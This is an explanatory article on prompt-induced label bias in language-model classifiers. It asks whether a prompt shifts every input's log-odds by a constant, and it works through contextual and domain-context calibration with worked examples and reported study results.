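# Prompt-induced bias in language models: a constant offset or an effect of the input's content

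## What prompt-induced bias is and how it is measured

Prompt-induced bias is the tendency of a language model to lean toward one answer because of how the prompt is written, regardless of the item it is judging. It appears when people use a model to sort items into a few fixed classes, such as film reviews into positive or negative, messages into hateful or neutral, or another model's answers into right or wrong. Changing the worked examples in the prompt, their order, or the words that name the classes changes many of the verdicts, even though the items stay the same. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of this instability in GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, to such leanings, and described the result as typically "a simple shift" in the model's output. Whether that description is accurate matters for correcting the bias.

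### From a prompt to a verdict

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To use it as a classifier without further training, one writes a prompt that ends where the label should appear. An example from Zhao and colleagues contains two labelled reviews, "Subpar acting" (Negative) and "Beautiful film" (Positive), then a third review, "Amazing", followed by "Sentiment:". One then compares the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word and takes the more probable one as the classification.

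The third review is the *input*, written x. Everything else in the prompt is the *prompt context*, written C. It includes the instructions, the template, the label names and the *demonstrations*, which are worked examples with their answers. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) uses the same notation, and uses "label bias" to mean a model's tendency to give some answers a higher probability regardless of x.

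The network computes a raw score for each token, called its *logit*, which can take any value. The *softmax* function turns the logits z into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all tokens.

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one divides the probability of one label by that of another. Taking the logarithm leaves a plain difference:

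s(x, C) = log [ p(positive) / p(negative) ] = z_positive − z_negative

This quantity is the *label log-odds*. The verdict is "positive" when it is above zero and "negative" when it is below. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, call it separation and use it to diagnose bias because it can be computed in a single pass through the network.

If the probabilities of the two labels sum to 1, a probability of 0.27 for "positive" corresponds to log-odds of about −1, 0.5 to 0, 0.73 to about 1, 0.88 to about 2, and 0.95 to about 3. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises 0.88 only to 0.95. The same shift in log-odds therefore changes the probability more for an ambiguous review than for a clear one. Testing whether a prompt shifts all inputs equally requires comparing log-odds rather than probabilities.

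### Where the lean comes from

Zhao and colleagues named three sources.

- *Majority-label bias* is a lean toward the label that most of the demonstrations carry.
- *Recency bias* is a lean toward the labels shown last.
- *Common-token bias* is a lean toward label words that occur often in the text on which developers first trained the model.

The last demonstration in a prompt can influence a model's answers more than the majority label does. When three positive demonstrations were followed by a negative one, a small version of GPT-3 answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of a balanced set of reviews. Changing only the order of the demonstrations could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

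Common-token bias has held up less well as an explanation. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3, sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent classes, chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist", and that a label word's frequency on the web correlated moderately (0.67) with how often the model chose it. Guo and Yuan tested the idea on five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, using balanced demonstrations and 20 pairs of label words. Where one word in a pair was much more common than the other, frequency predicted which word the model favored in only 7 of 14 cases, no better than chance. The models' scores for the label words, measured without demonstrations or an input in the prompt, matched the favored word in 28 of 37 cases. This suggests that models do favor some label words over others, but that word frequency predicts the preference poorly. *Mitigating Label Length Bias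 in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) adds another source of bias, the length of the label names in tokens.

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, sorted the sources of bias by the part of the set-up they belong to. Vanilla-label bias comes from the label names alone and context-label bias from the prompt context. The third kind, domain-label bias, was new and comes from the task's vocabulary. Given random English words, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, assigned roughly equal probability to "hate" and "neutral". When the random words came from a hate-speech detection dataset of tweets, it assigned "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the words formed no sentence that could be hateful.

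A model's total lean is hard to split into one part that belongs to the model and another that the prompt adds, because nobody can observe a model's answer without some prompt, and the two parts do not always add up in an obvious way. Guo and Yuan found that, with no demonstrations, a model named iLLaDA leaned slightly toward "safe" when judging whether requests were safe or unsafe. With at least four demonstrations, evenly divided between the labels, it answered "unsafe" every time, in all 51 arrangements they tried. On questions of opinion, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found that only about a quarter of the strong preferences of four models survived when they recast the question in a different scenario, so most of these preferences depended on the wording.

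### Ways of measuring it

The simplest measure of bias is how far a model's answers stray from an even split on a test set where each answer is correct equally often. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) calculate this distance as half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's actual share and its even share. With two answers, the result ranges from 0 to 0.5, where 0.5 means that the model always gives the same answer. They found bias of varying size in 12 open models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.41 on a set of yes-no questions about short passages, so it gave one of the two answers about 91% of the time. It got 59% right, the highest accuracy possible with that split, so the rarer answer was correct nearly every time the model gave it. The model could therefore tell some of the items apart, but the bias hid any further ability it had.

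Accuracy alone would not have revealed this. On a balanced two-label set, a model that always gives the same label scores 50%, and so does one that guesses. Reif and Schwartz therefore proposed two further measures. Their bias score averages the probabilities that the model assigns to each label, with equal weight for each true class, and takes the distance from an even distribution. Their outcome measure is the spread of accuracy across the classes, divided by overall accuracy. The two can disagree. If a model assigns 55% to one label and 45% to the other on every item, its bias score is small, but it never gives the second label. Across 279 tasks and ten models of the Llama 2 generation, instruction tuning (further training on following requests) improved the outcome measure but often made the bias score worse.

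These figures all average over inputs. They can show that a bias exists and how large it is on average, but a bias of the same size on every input can produce the same average as one that is large on some inputs and very small on others. The log-odds of individual inputs preserve this difference, so they are the main evidence for deciding whether the bias is a constant offset or depends on the input's content.

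Newer models still show this bias, though its size depends on how they are used. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-no questions about words like "probably" and "might", with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. Most models leaned toward Yes or toward No regardless of which answer was logically correct. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, did much better when the right answer was No. The overall results need careful interpretation because half of the questions were negated, and forms such as "does it not follow that" confused even strong models. Claude Opus 4.7 leans clearly toward No overall but shows almost no lean on the questions without negation, where it was right 89% of the time when the answer was Yes and 87% when it was No. Sonnet 4.6 still shows a lean on those questions (99%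 against 65%).

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a related bias, toward particular positions in a multiple-choice list, in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They moved the correct answer from A through to D and recorded how much accuracy varied. With five demonstrations in the prompt, it varied by 57 points for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, and by 2 for GPT-5.2. Adding the demonstrations raised the variation for DeepSeek-V3.2 from under 2 points to 10. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the variation for most models, and it was lower still for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode, where the model reasons at length before it answers.

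### Two meanings of "calibration"

Researchers call removing such a lean "calibration", a word that already had another meaning in statistics, where a model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, gives the standard example that about 70% of the patients to whom a model assigns a 70% chance of a disease should turn out to have it. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Zhao and colleagues compared their procedure to zeroing a weighing scale and noted that its aim was distinct from statistical calibration.

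Label bias and miscalibration can occur separately. Suppose a model answers "positive" for half of a balanced set and "negative" for the other half, always with 99% confidence, and is right 80% of the time in both halves. It favors neither label but is badly overconfident. Now suppose that 90% of reviews are positive and the model gives every review a 0.9 probability of being positive. Its confidence is exactly right, but it predicts "positive" every time without distinguishing between reviews.

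Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, argue that methods for removing prompt-induced bias aim at accuracy and neglect statistical calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, they measured an average gap of about 12 points between the two before any correction. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that a model will often be statistically calibrated after ordinary pretraining, and that later reinforcement learning can undo this. Correcting for prompt-induced bias cannot be expected to repair miscalibration caused by reinforcement learning.

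### The same push for every input, or different pushes

A prompt that leans toward "positive" may shift the log-odds of that label by the same amount for two reviews, or by more for one than for the other. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the log-odds of "positive", with the probability in brackets.

| Review | Original prompt | Leaning prompt, same push | Leaning prompt, different pushes |
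|---|---|---|---|
| "Beautiful film." | 2.0 (0.88) | 3.0 (0.95) | 2.2 (0.90) |
| "It runs for two hours." | 0.0 (0.50) | 1.0 (0.73) | 1.8 (0.86) |

The leaning prompt adds 1 on average in both of the last two columns. In the first of these, the shift is a *constant offset*, meaning it depends on the prompt context and not on the review. Subtracting 1 from every value therefore restores the original values and the confidence they expressed. The offset has to be measured once for each prompt context. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that this takes more work for systems that pick new demonstrations for every query, since each new set needs its own measurement.

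In the last column the bias is *input-dependent*. Subtracting the average of 1 leaves the clear review at 1.2, a probability of 0.77, and the review that expresses no opinion at 0.8, a probability of 0.69. The first now looks doubtful and the second fairly positive. Subtracting a single number can't correct both scores, and someone who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

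Good accuracy after a correction does not show whether the bias is a constant offset or varies with the input. With one of Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompts, GPT-3 called far too many reviews positive, and raising the threshold for a positive label from 0.5 to 0.68 (about 0.75 in log-odds) brought accuracy to 94%. A constant offset would produce this result, but so would a bias that varied between reviews, provided that few reviews ended up on the wrong side of the new threshold. The difference may not matter for sorting reviews, but it does if a person or another program will act on the model's confidence, for instance by passing doubtful cases to a human.

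Prompt-induced bias also matters when a model grades other models, which is now a standard way of scoring open-ended answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B accept or reject a fixed set of 200 answers to questions about videos. With one "Yes" among its four demonstrations, it accepted 58%, close to the 56.5% that human annotators accepted. With three, it accepted 86%. If the extra "Yes" examples raised every answer's score equally, a developer could measure the increase and subtract it. If they raised the scores of fluent wrong answers more than those of clumsy right ones, the ranking of the systems under test could also change, and subtracting a constant would not restore it. Ahmad and colleagues recorded the verdicts but not the logits, and the verdicts are consistent with either explanation.

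## What a constant offset assumes and what would refute it

If a prompt shifts every input's score by the same amount, we can write that shift as an equation and compare it with rival hypotheses. Let s*(x) be the label log-odds that input x would receive if the prompt context had no effect on the answer. We can't observe s*(x), but the hypotheses make different predictions about the scores a model produces, which an experiment can test.

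### Four hypotheses

The simplest hypothesis is the constant offset:

s(x, C) = s*(x) + b(C)

Here b(C) is the offset. The "simple shift" that Zhao and colleagues described fits this equation, and many corrections assume it. *Logit-Attention Divergence* (2026) says that position bias is usually assumed to be a "static, content-independent offset" and argues that this assumption fails for questions about several images at once.

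A second hypothesis adds a slope:

s(x, C) = a(C) s*(x) + b(C)

The factor a(C) stretches all scores if it is above 1 and shrinks them if it is between 0 and 1. If a(C) is 0.5 and there is no offset, a score of 4 becomes 2 and a score of −1 becomes −0.5, so clear cases move further than doubtful ones. The shift varies between inputs only with s*(x), the score without the prompt's influence, so two reviews with the same s*(x) still score the same under the prompt.

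The third possibility is a domain-dependent offset:

s(x, C) = s*(x) + b(C, d(x))

Here d(x) is the dataset or subject area that x comes from. A prompt might add 1 to the score of every film review and subtract 0.5 from the score of every tweet. Fei and colleagues found that random words from hate-speech tweets drew the answer "hate", which makes a domain-dependent offset plausible. An experiment on a single dataset can't distinguish it from a constant offset, because all the inputs share one domain. A model could also show both a domain-dependent offset and a slope.

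The last hypothesis lets the shift depend on the input in any way at all:

s(x, C) = s*(x) + b(x, C)

This equation fits every possible set of scores, because one can define b(x, C) as the difference between the model's output and s*(x). A good fit is therefore no evidence for it.

The hypotheses differ in how many free parameters they have, and so in how many ways the data could contradict them. Suppose 100 inputs are each scored under two prompts, giving 200 scores. The constant-offset hypothesis needs one parameter for each input and one for the difference between the prompts, 101 in all, so the data could contradict it in 99 independent ways. Adding a slope takes one more parameter and leaves 98. The unrestricted hypothesis has at least as many parameters as there are scores, so no set of scores could contradict it.

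The hypothesis that the bias depends on the input becomes testable once it specifies which property of the input matters. Until then, it means only that the simpler equations have failed. For example, a prompt might shift predictions more for short reviews than for long ones, or more for reviews that more closely resemble the last demonstration. One could fit either relation on some inputs and check it on others.

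### Why a prompt might add a constant

There is a theoretical reason to expect a constant offset in some cases, and it comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. For two labels, in logarithms:

log [P(positive | x) / P(negative | x)] = log [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)] + log [P(positive) / P(negative)]

The first term on the right is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the words of this review are among positive reviews than among negative ones. The second is the log prior ratio, which measures how much more common positive reviews are than negative ones overall. The input x appears only in the first term. If the share of positive reviews rises from 50% to 73%, the second term rises from 0 to about 1, and the log-odds of every review rise by the same amount.

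Statisticians know this situation as prior shift or label shift. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from a medical example. Researchers train a classifier on a sample in which half the people have a disease, then apply it to a population where the disease is rarer. Provided that sick people look the same in both groups, and healthy people do too, the correction is to multiply the probability of each class by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. In log-odds this adds one constant:

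new score = old score + log (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If 10% of the population has the disease, the constant is log(1/9), or about −2.2. It changes a classifier probability of 0.5 to 0.1, 0.9 to 0.5, and 0.99 to 0.92.

Saerens and colleagues also gave a method for when the new share is unknown. It corrects the probabilities with a provisional share, averages them to get a better estimate of the share, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained a small neural network on artificial data with equal classes and applied it to test sets where one class made up 10% of the cases. The method estimated the share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% when they supplied the true share. They also tested statistically whether the shares had changed. The result was significant in all ten runs at every altered share and in none of the runs where the share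 had stayed at 50%. However, the test assumes that the cases within each class look the same as before. Applied to prompts, it could show that the prior had changed, but it couldn't rule out other changes.

To carry the argument over to prompts, one makes every term depend on C:

s(x, C) = log [P(x | positive, C) / P(x | negative, C)] + log [P(positive | C) / P(negative | C)]

A language model assigns probabilities to reviews as well as to labels, so Bayes' rule defines all of these quantities and the equation holds for any prompt. Whether the offset is constant depends on which term the prompt changes. An extra positive demonstration might raise only the expected share of positive reviews, in which case every score rises by the same amount. But demonstrations that label sarcastic reviews "negative" may greatly lower the score of "Oh wonderful, another sequel" and leave the score of "Subpar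 acting" unchanged. Such a prompt changes what the words count as evidence for, so no constant describes its effect.

A constant offset is a slightly weaker claim than a pure prior shift. For example, if a prompt makes some phrase twice as probable under both labels, the likelihoods change but their ratio and the log-odds do not.

*Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning* (Gundem, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same decomposition to compare a model's log-odds with the correct ones. The gap between them is the sum of a constant "label marginal shift" and a "class conditional shift" that varies with the input. The paper then approximates the whole gap with a slope and an offset. The slope can account for the input-dependent part only to the extent that this part varies in proportion to the model's score, so it would not capture the error on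 the sarcastic review above.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) reports evidence that prompts mostly change the prior. It tested models of the GPT-2 and GPT-J generation on film reviews, using prompts with four demonstrations whose labels and order varied. For each prompt, it measured the probability that a randomly chosen positive review scores above a randomly chosen negative one. For GPT2-XL, the average was typically above 0.95 and stable across prompts, while F1, which measures the quality of the predicted labels, hardly reached 0.8 on average and varied widely. The model evidently ranked most reviews correctly but put the cutoff between the labels in the wrong place.

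A prior shift would produce that pattern, but the support is weaker than it looks. A slope would produce it too, because multiplying every score by 1.5 leaves the ranking unchanged. Two prompts can also both reach 0.95 while misranking different reviews. The paper did not measure the likelihoods themselves and presents ranking quality as a substitute. It also tried Saerens and colleagues' iterative procedure for estimating the true share of each label, but the estimates were so unstable that results fell below those of the uncorrected model.

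One possible reason is that the argument from Bayes' rule needs reasonably accurate probabilities. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) makes this point about classifiers in general, noting that a constant correction is not enough if the probabilities are miscalibrated even without label shift. A model that counts each piece of evidence twice doubles the log likelihood ratio, and correcting that requires multiplying by a slope. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that, when class proportions changed, fitting an offset and a slope before applying the iterative procedure gave the lowest calibration error for most of the systems it compared.

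### The difference test

To test for a constant offset directly, one scores the same inputs under two prompts and subtracts. The unobservable s*(x) cancels:

s(x, C₂) − s(x, C₁) = b(C₂) − b(C₁)

The right-hand side does not contain x, so the difference must be the same for every input. Testing this does not require knowing the correct answers or assuming what an unbiased score would be.

The invented scores below show three possible outcomes. A to D are four prompts, and the brackets give the change from prompt A.

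| Review | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Beautiful film." | 2.0 | 2.8 (+0.8) | 3.0 (+1.0) | 2.8 (+0.8) |
| "It runs for two hours." | 0.0 | 0.8 (+0.8) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.1 (+0.1) |
| "Subpar acting." | −1.5 | −0.7 (+0.8) | −2.25 (−0.75) | 1.0 (+2.5) |

Prompt B raises all three reviews' scores by 0.8 relative to prompt A, as a constant offset requires. Prompt C does not fit a constant offset, because its differences from A range from −0.75 to 1.0. Each score under C is 1.5 times the score under A, so C has a slope of 1.5 and no offset. Its average difference is less than 0.1 because the positive and negative differences nearly cancel.

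Prompt D fits neither pattern. A straight line through its first two reviews has a slope of 1.35 and an offset of 0.1, which predicts a score of about −1.9 for "Subpar acting", but the actual score is 1.0. That review also scores higher than the one about the running time under prompt D and lower under prompt A, and no offset or positive slope can reverse the order of two scores.

The example needs three reviews because a straight line passes through any two points. Two inputs can refute a constant offset, but refuting an offset combined with a slope requires a third. Testing a domain-dependent offset requires several inputs from each domain. If the three reviews above came from different domains, a separate offset for each would fit prompt D perfectly without explaining the results.

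The test requires both prompts to stay fixed while the inputs vary. Systems that pick new demonstrations for each query, which *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* calls dynamic in-context learning, change C along with x, so their differences could vary between inputs even if each prompt added a constant. The test also yields only relative offsets, such as b(B) − b(A), because a bias that all the prompts share cancels along with s*(x). The differences probably won't match exactly, so the useful measures are how much variation remains after fitting the best constant and how much of that variation a slope removes.

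Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, came close to running this test on real models. They asked open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters yes-no questions about pictures, with and without irrelevant text in the prompt, and recorded the log-odds of "Yes" each time. In their main experiments, each question received its own random sentence from Wikipedia, so the added text varied. In two control runs, they added the same introductory phrase to every question, with no sentence after it.

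One of these phrases introduced a caption "possibly related to the image". For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023, a straight line relating the scores with the phrase to the scores without it had a slope of 0.58 and an offset of −0.91, and accounted for 94% of the variation in the scores with the phrase. On this line, a question that scored 2 without the phrase drops to about 0.3, while one that scored −2 barely moves. A more neutral phrase gave a slope of 0.82 and an offset of −0.46. In both runs the shift depended on the original score, whereas a constant offset would shift every score by the same amount.

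A fitted slope below 1 can be a statistical artefact, because random variation in the original scores flattens the line, but the averages from the main experiment suggest that the shrinkage was real. When a random sentence followed the "possibly related" phrase, scores fell by 1.96 on average for questions whose correct answer was Yes and rose by 0.16 for those whose correct answer was No, which shrank the gap between the two groups from 4.86 to 2.74. To check whether the added text contributed a bias of its own, Wang and colleagues showed the model the text with a blank picture and subtracted the bias they measured. The slope stayed near 0.55.

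For Qwen2-VL-7B, the straight line accounted for only 42% to 63% of the variation on three of the four benchmarks. The rest could be input-dependent bias, but some of it may come from the random sentences, which differed from question to question.

### Why accuracy is weak evidence

Most published comparisons report accuracy, which is much weaker evidence about the form of the bias. With two answers, subtracting an offset b from the score s changes the rule for a "positive" verdict from s > 0 to s > b. Then dividing by a positive slope a changes no verdicts, since (s − b)/a > 0 exactly when s > b. Any correction that keeps the scores in order, even a nonlinear one, likewise gives a "positive" verdict when s > c, for some number c.

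All order-preserving corrections therefore amount to choosing one threshold on the same scores. If one correction gives higher accuracy than another, its threshold is better, and the comparison may show only that.

Prompt D shows that accuracy can be misleading, because a constant correction can make every verdict right even when the bias is far from constant. On a test set containing only "Beautiful film" and "Subpar acting", the model's scores with prompt D are 2.8 and 1.0, so it classifies both as positive and gets 50% right. Subtracting 1.9 changes the scores to 0.9 and −0.9 and raises accuracy to 100%. But the same subtraction takes the review about the running time to −1.8, a probability of 0.14 for "positive", compared with 0.5 under prompt A.

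Wang and colleagues fitted four relations between the scores with and without an irrelevant sentence, this time without the phrase about a caption. They tested the relations on questions they had set aside, then used each one to undo the sentence's effect on LLaVA's scores.

| Assumed relation | Variation explained (R²) | Average error in log-odds | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.52 | 1.34 | 80.0% |
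| Slope only | 0.64 | 1.25 | 80.0% |
| Offset only | 0.76 | 0.93 | 85.4% |
| Slope and offset | 0.92 | 0.52 | 85.5% |

Without the sentence, the model's accuracy was 86.4%. Correcting for a slope alone leaves accuracy at 80.0%, because dividing a score by a positive number never changes its sign. Adding a slope to the offset correction cuts the average error almost in half but improves accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would have concluded that a constant offset explained the effect.

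Guo and Yuan wrote several common corrections in threshold form and showed that they differ only in how they choose c. One exception uses the model's score for the same input without demonstrations, so its threshold varies with the input. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) draws the corrections as boundaries on a plane with one axis for each label's score. Some corrections rotate the boundary and others shift it, but a rotation is also a shift in log-odds, because it compares the ratio of the two probabilities with a constant. A curved boundary can behave differently because it may cut the range of scores in more than one place.

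A return to balanced answers is even weaker evidence of a constant offset. Guo and Yuan examined 45 conditions in which a model gave nearly the same label to every input. Subtracting each condition's average score restored a rough balance in all 45, which they called "the formal signature of query-independent bias". But a threshold at the average splits almost any set of scores into two sizeable groups, unless a few extreme values pull the average far from the middle, so the result would look much the same if the bias had varied from input to input. Accuracy recovered in 36 of the conditions, which shows that the scores there still separated the classes fairly well, but not that the bias was the same for every input.

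A failed correction doesn't refute a constant offset either. In Guo and Yuan's other nine conditions, the scores carried no information about the input after they subtracted the average. An offset may have been present, but removing it couldn't recover information the scores didn't contain. *Logit-Attention Divergence* reports that the model's scores for the answer positions change little with the correct image's position, and argues that subtracting a constant therefore can't help the model find that image. The scores would also look this way if they combined a constant offset with little information about the correct answer.

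Accuracy can refute a constant offset if prompt A separates the classes well at some threshold and no threshold does as well under prompt D. Prompt D must then have changed the order of some inputs, which neither an offset nor a positive slope can do. Equal accuracy at the best thresholds proves little, because different orderings can give the same accuracy, just as they can give the same ranking score.

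Confidence measures are more sensitive to a slope than accuracy is, but they can miss an offset. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, a label bias large enough to disturb the estimated class shares raised the calibration error of the top answer only from 0.010 to 0.012.

### Three or more answers

When there are more than two answers, a constant offset becomes a list of numbers, one for each label k:

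z_k(x, C) = z*_k(x) + b_k(C)

Here z_k is the label's logit and z*_k is the logit it would have without the prompt's influence. Adding the same amount to every label's logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between the offsets matter. Three labels therefore have two independent offsets, and the 14 classes of encyclopedia entries that Zhao and colleagues used have 13. The argument from Bayes' rule also applies here, and the new and old shares of each class determine its offset.

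With three or more labels, the verdict goes to the label with the highest score. A single threshold no longer determines it, so different corrections can change the verdict in ways that are impossible with two labels. Suppose that, measured against "neutral", a review has log-odds of 1.0 for "positive" and 0.8 for "negative". Halving both leaves "positive" ahead. Halving only the first gives 0.5 against 0.8, which changes the verdict to "negative" without any offset. Accuracy can therefore reveal a slope that differs between labels, but a slope common to all labels still does not affect the verdicts once the offsets are removed.

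Gundem and colleagues report a large effect of this kind on film reviews with five grades of sentiment. With eight demonstrations, Qwen2-7B reached about 25% under corrections that only add offsets and 44% under their method, which fits a slope for each label. They attribute the gain to a negative slope, which reverses the model's ranking, as no offset can. But the comparison does not isolate the slope, because their method learned from the demonstrations' labels and the offset-only corrections did not use those labels to set their offsets. Measuring the slopes' contribution would require fitting the best four offsets to the same labels and comparing the result with their method.

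With more than two labels, the difference test is applied to each pair of labels by checking whether the log-odds differ between the two prompts by the same amount for every input. A prompt may pass for one pair and fail for another. For example, it may add a constant to the log-odds of "positive" against "negative" but push only the ambiguous reviews toward "neutral".

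## Measuring the bias with inputs that carry no content

Comparing two prompts reveals only the difference between their offsets. Correcting a single prompt requires b(C) itself, which we can't calculate from ordinary inputs because we don't know their unbiased scores s*(x). An input without content might reveal it. "N/A" gives no reason to answer either "positive" or "negative", so its unbiased log-odds should be 0, and any other score should reflect the bias. Zhao and colleagues based contextual calibration on this reasoning. The method works only if the content-free input is neutral and the prompt shifts the scores of real inputs by the same amount.

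### Contextual calibration step by step

Zhao and colleagues took the prompt with two labelled reviews, "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film", and put "N/A" in place of the third review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The estimate of b(C) for this prompt is the log-odds, log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48.

The correction then divides each label's probability for a real review by the same label's probability for "N/A". The published formula is:

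q = softmax(Wp + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

Here p holds the label probabilities for the review, rescaled to sum to 1, and p_cf holds those for the content-free input. W is a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each probability by its own factor, 1/0.618 = 1.62 for "Positive" and 1/0.382 = 2.62 for "Negative". The label with the larger result is the prediction. The prediction is therefore "Positive" only when that label's probability is above 0.618, instead of 0.5.

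In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction:

log [(p₊ / 0.618) / (p₋ / 0.382)] = s(x, C) − 0.48

Every review loses 0.48, regardless of its content. Contextual calibration therefore corrects for a constant offset, even though its formula makes the correction through the weights W and leaves the bias term b at zero.

The softmax in the formula does not change which label is chosen, but it changes the confidence. Softmax normally operates on logits, but Zhao and colleagues applied it to rescaled probabilities because OpenAI's interface to GPT-3 returned only probabilities. Taking logarithms first would have solved the problem, since log probabilities differ from logits by the same amount for every label.

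| Original probability of "Positive" | After subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds | After the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 0.618 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The two versions agree near the threshold but diverge far from it, where the formula can't give any review more than 0.83 for "Positive", even if the model was certain. This doesn't affect Zhao and colleagues' accuracy figures, because they used only the verdicts. Subtracting in log-odds is better for anyone who wants to keep the model's confidence.

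They also tried subtracting p_cf from the probabilities instead of dividing by it. With two labels, this gives the same threshold of 0.618. With more labels, it is no longer a constant offset in log-odds. Subtracting did worse than dividing on classification but better on tasks where the model had to produce a word from its whole vocabulary.

### The results with GPT-3

In their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three fillers: "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. They tested GPT-3 at 2.7 and 175 billion parameters on six classification datasets, with zero, one, four or eight demonstrations. Contextual calibration raised accuracy in 43 of these 48 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by less than a percentage point in four. The largest gain was from 22.0% to 59.7%, for the bigger model on encyclopedia entries without demonstrations. Gains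 were small where the model already did well, as on film reviews with four demonstrations (93.6% to 94.3%).

To see how good the estimated offset was, they compared it with an "oracle" that used labelled data to find the best diagonal W for AGNews, a set of news articles on four topics. Contextual calibration did almost as well. A diagonal W can only apply constant offsets, so the comparison shows that the fillers gave nearly the best constant, but not how much more a correction that varied between articles would have helped.

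The direct evidence for a "simple shift" is more limited than the accuracy results. It consists of a plot of 25 reviews under the one sentiment prompt for which a threshold of 0.68 worked well. Without scores from a second prompt, the plot can't show whether the reviews' scores moved by equal amounts. Zhao and colleagues' claim that the bias is "typically" a simple shift is based on the accuracy gains across the other tasks, which are weak evidence about the form of the bias.

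### What a filler's score contains

Every filler improved GPT-3's accuracy on both film reviews and news articles, but the size of the improvement depended on the filler. With one demonstration, GPT-3 classified 66.5% of film reviews correctly before any correction. Calibrating with the word "the" raised this to 69.1%, with "N/A" to 74.2%, and with "the man." to 79.4%. No filler was best on both tasks. Accuracy was higher with "abc" than with "N/A" on film reviews (77.5% against 74.2%) but lower on news articles (57.3% against 64.5%).

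If the offset is constant, a filler f receives the score

s(f, C) = s*(f) + b(C)

and this equals b(C) only if s*(f) is 0. When fillers give different scores under the same prompt, they can't all be neutral. That is no evidence against a constant offset, which allows different inputs to have different unbiased scores. It does require the gap between two fillers to stay the same under every prompt, because b(C) cancels when one subtracts one filler's score from the other's. Checking this would take the scores of several fillers under several prompts, and Zhao and colleagues published accuracies.

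The equation also shows why a poor filler can still be useful. Subtracting its score from a real input's score leaves

s(x, C) − s(f, C) = s*(x) − s*(f)

The prompt context no longer appears. The remaining error, s*(f), is the same for every prompt, so the verdicts should stop depending on the prompt, though they may all lean a little to one side. A slope would multiply the right-hand side by a positive number, which would not change its sign. Some of the GPT-3 results fit this prediction well. On news articles with four demonstrations, the standard deviation of the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy across sets of demonstrations was 10.9 points before the correction and 1.3 after it. Other results fit badly. When the smaller model sorted questions by type, the standard deviation rose from 11.5 to 13.2 points after the correction.

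### Words from the task's own texts

"N/A" takes the place of the input in the real prompt, alongside the real label names, so its score can reflect a preference for a label name or the influence of the demonstrations. Fei and colleagues argued that, because "N/A" contains none of the task's vocabulary, its score leaves out domain-label bias, the bias that comes from the texts to be classified. They illustrated this with an imagined classifier that labels patients "sick" or "healthy". Medical descriptions mostly concern people with health problems, so ordinary medical words may push a model toward "sick" even when they give no information about the patient's health.

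They measured domain-label bias by comparing two kinds of random text, one made of general English words and one of words from the dataset:

bias = ½ Σ_y |P(y | x_Eng) − P(y | x_dom)|

The words of the hate-speech tweets moved GPT-J's prediction from an even split to 0.95 for "hate", so the measure for this dataset is about ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45. The maximum from an even split is 0.5. Among 24 datasets, detection tasks like this one had the largest values, and entailment tasks, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, had the smallest. Values were low for film reviews and higher for financial statements and poems.

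Domain-context calibration replaces "N/A" with such random text. It works as follows:

1. Pool the words of the unlabelled texts in the dataset. About 50 texts are enough.
2. Draw as many words at random as an average text contains.
3. Put this string in the place of the input, keep the rest of the prompt, and record the label probabilities.
4. Repeat this 20 times and average the probabilities.
5. Divide the label probabilities of each real input by these averages.

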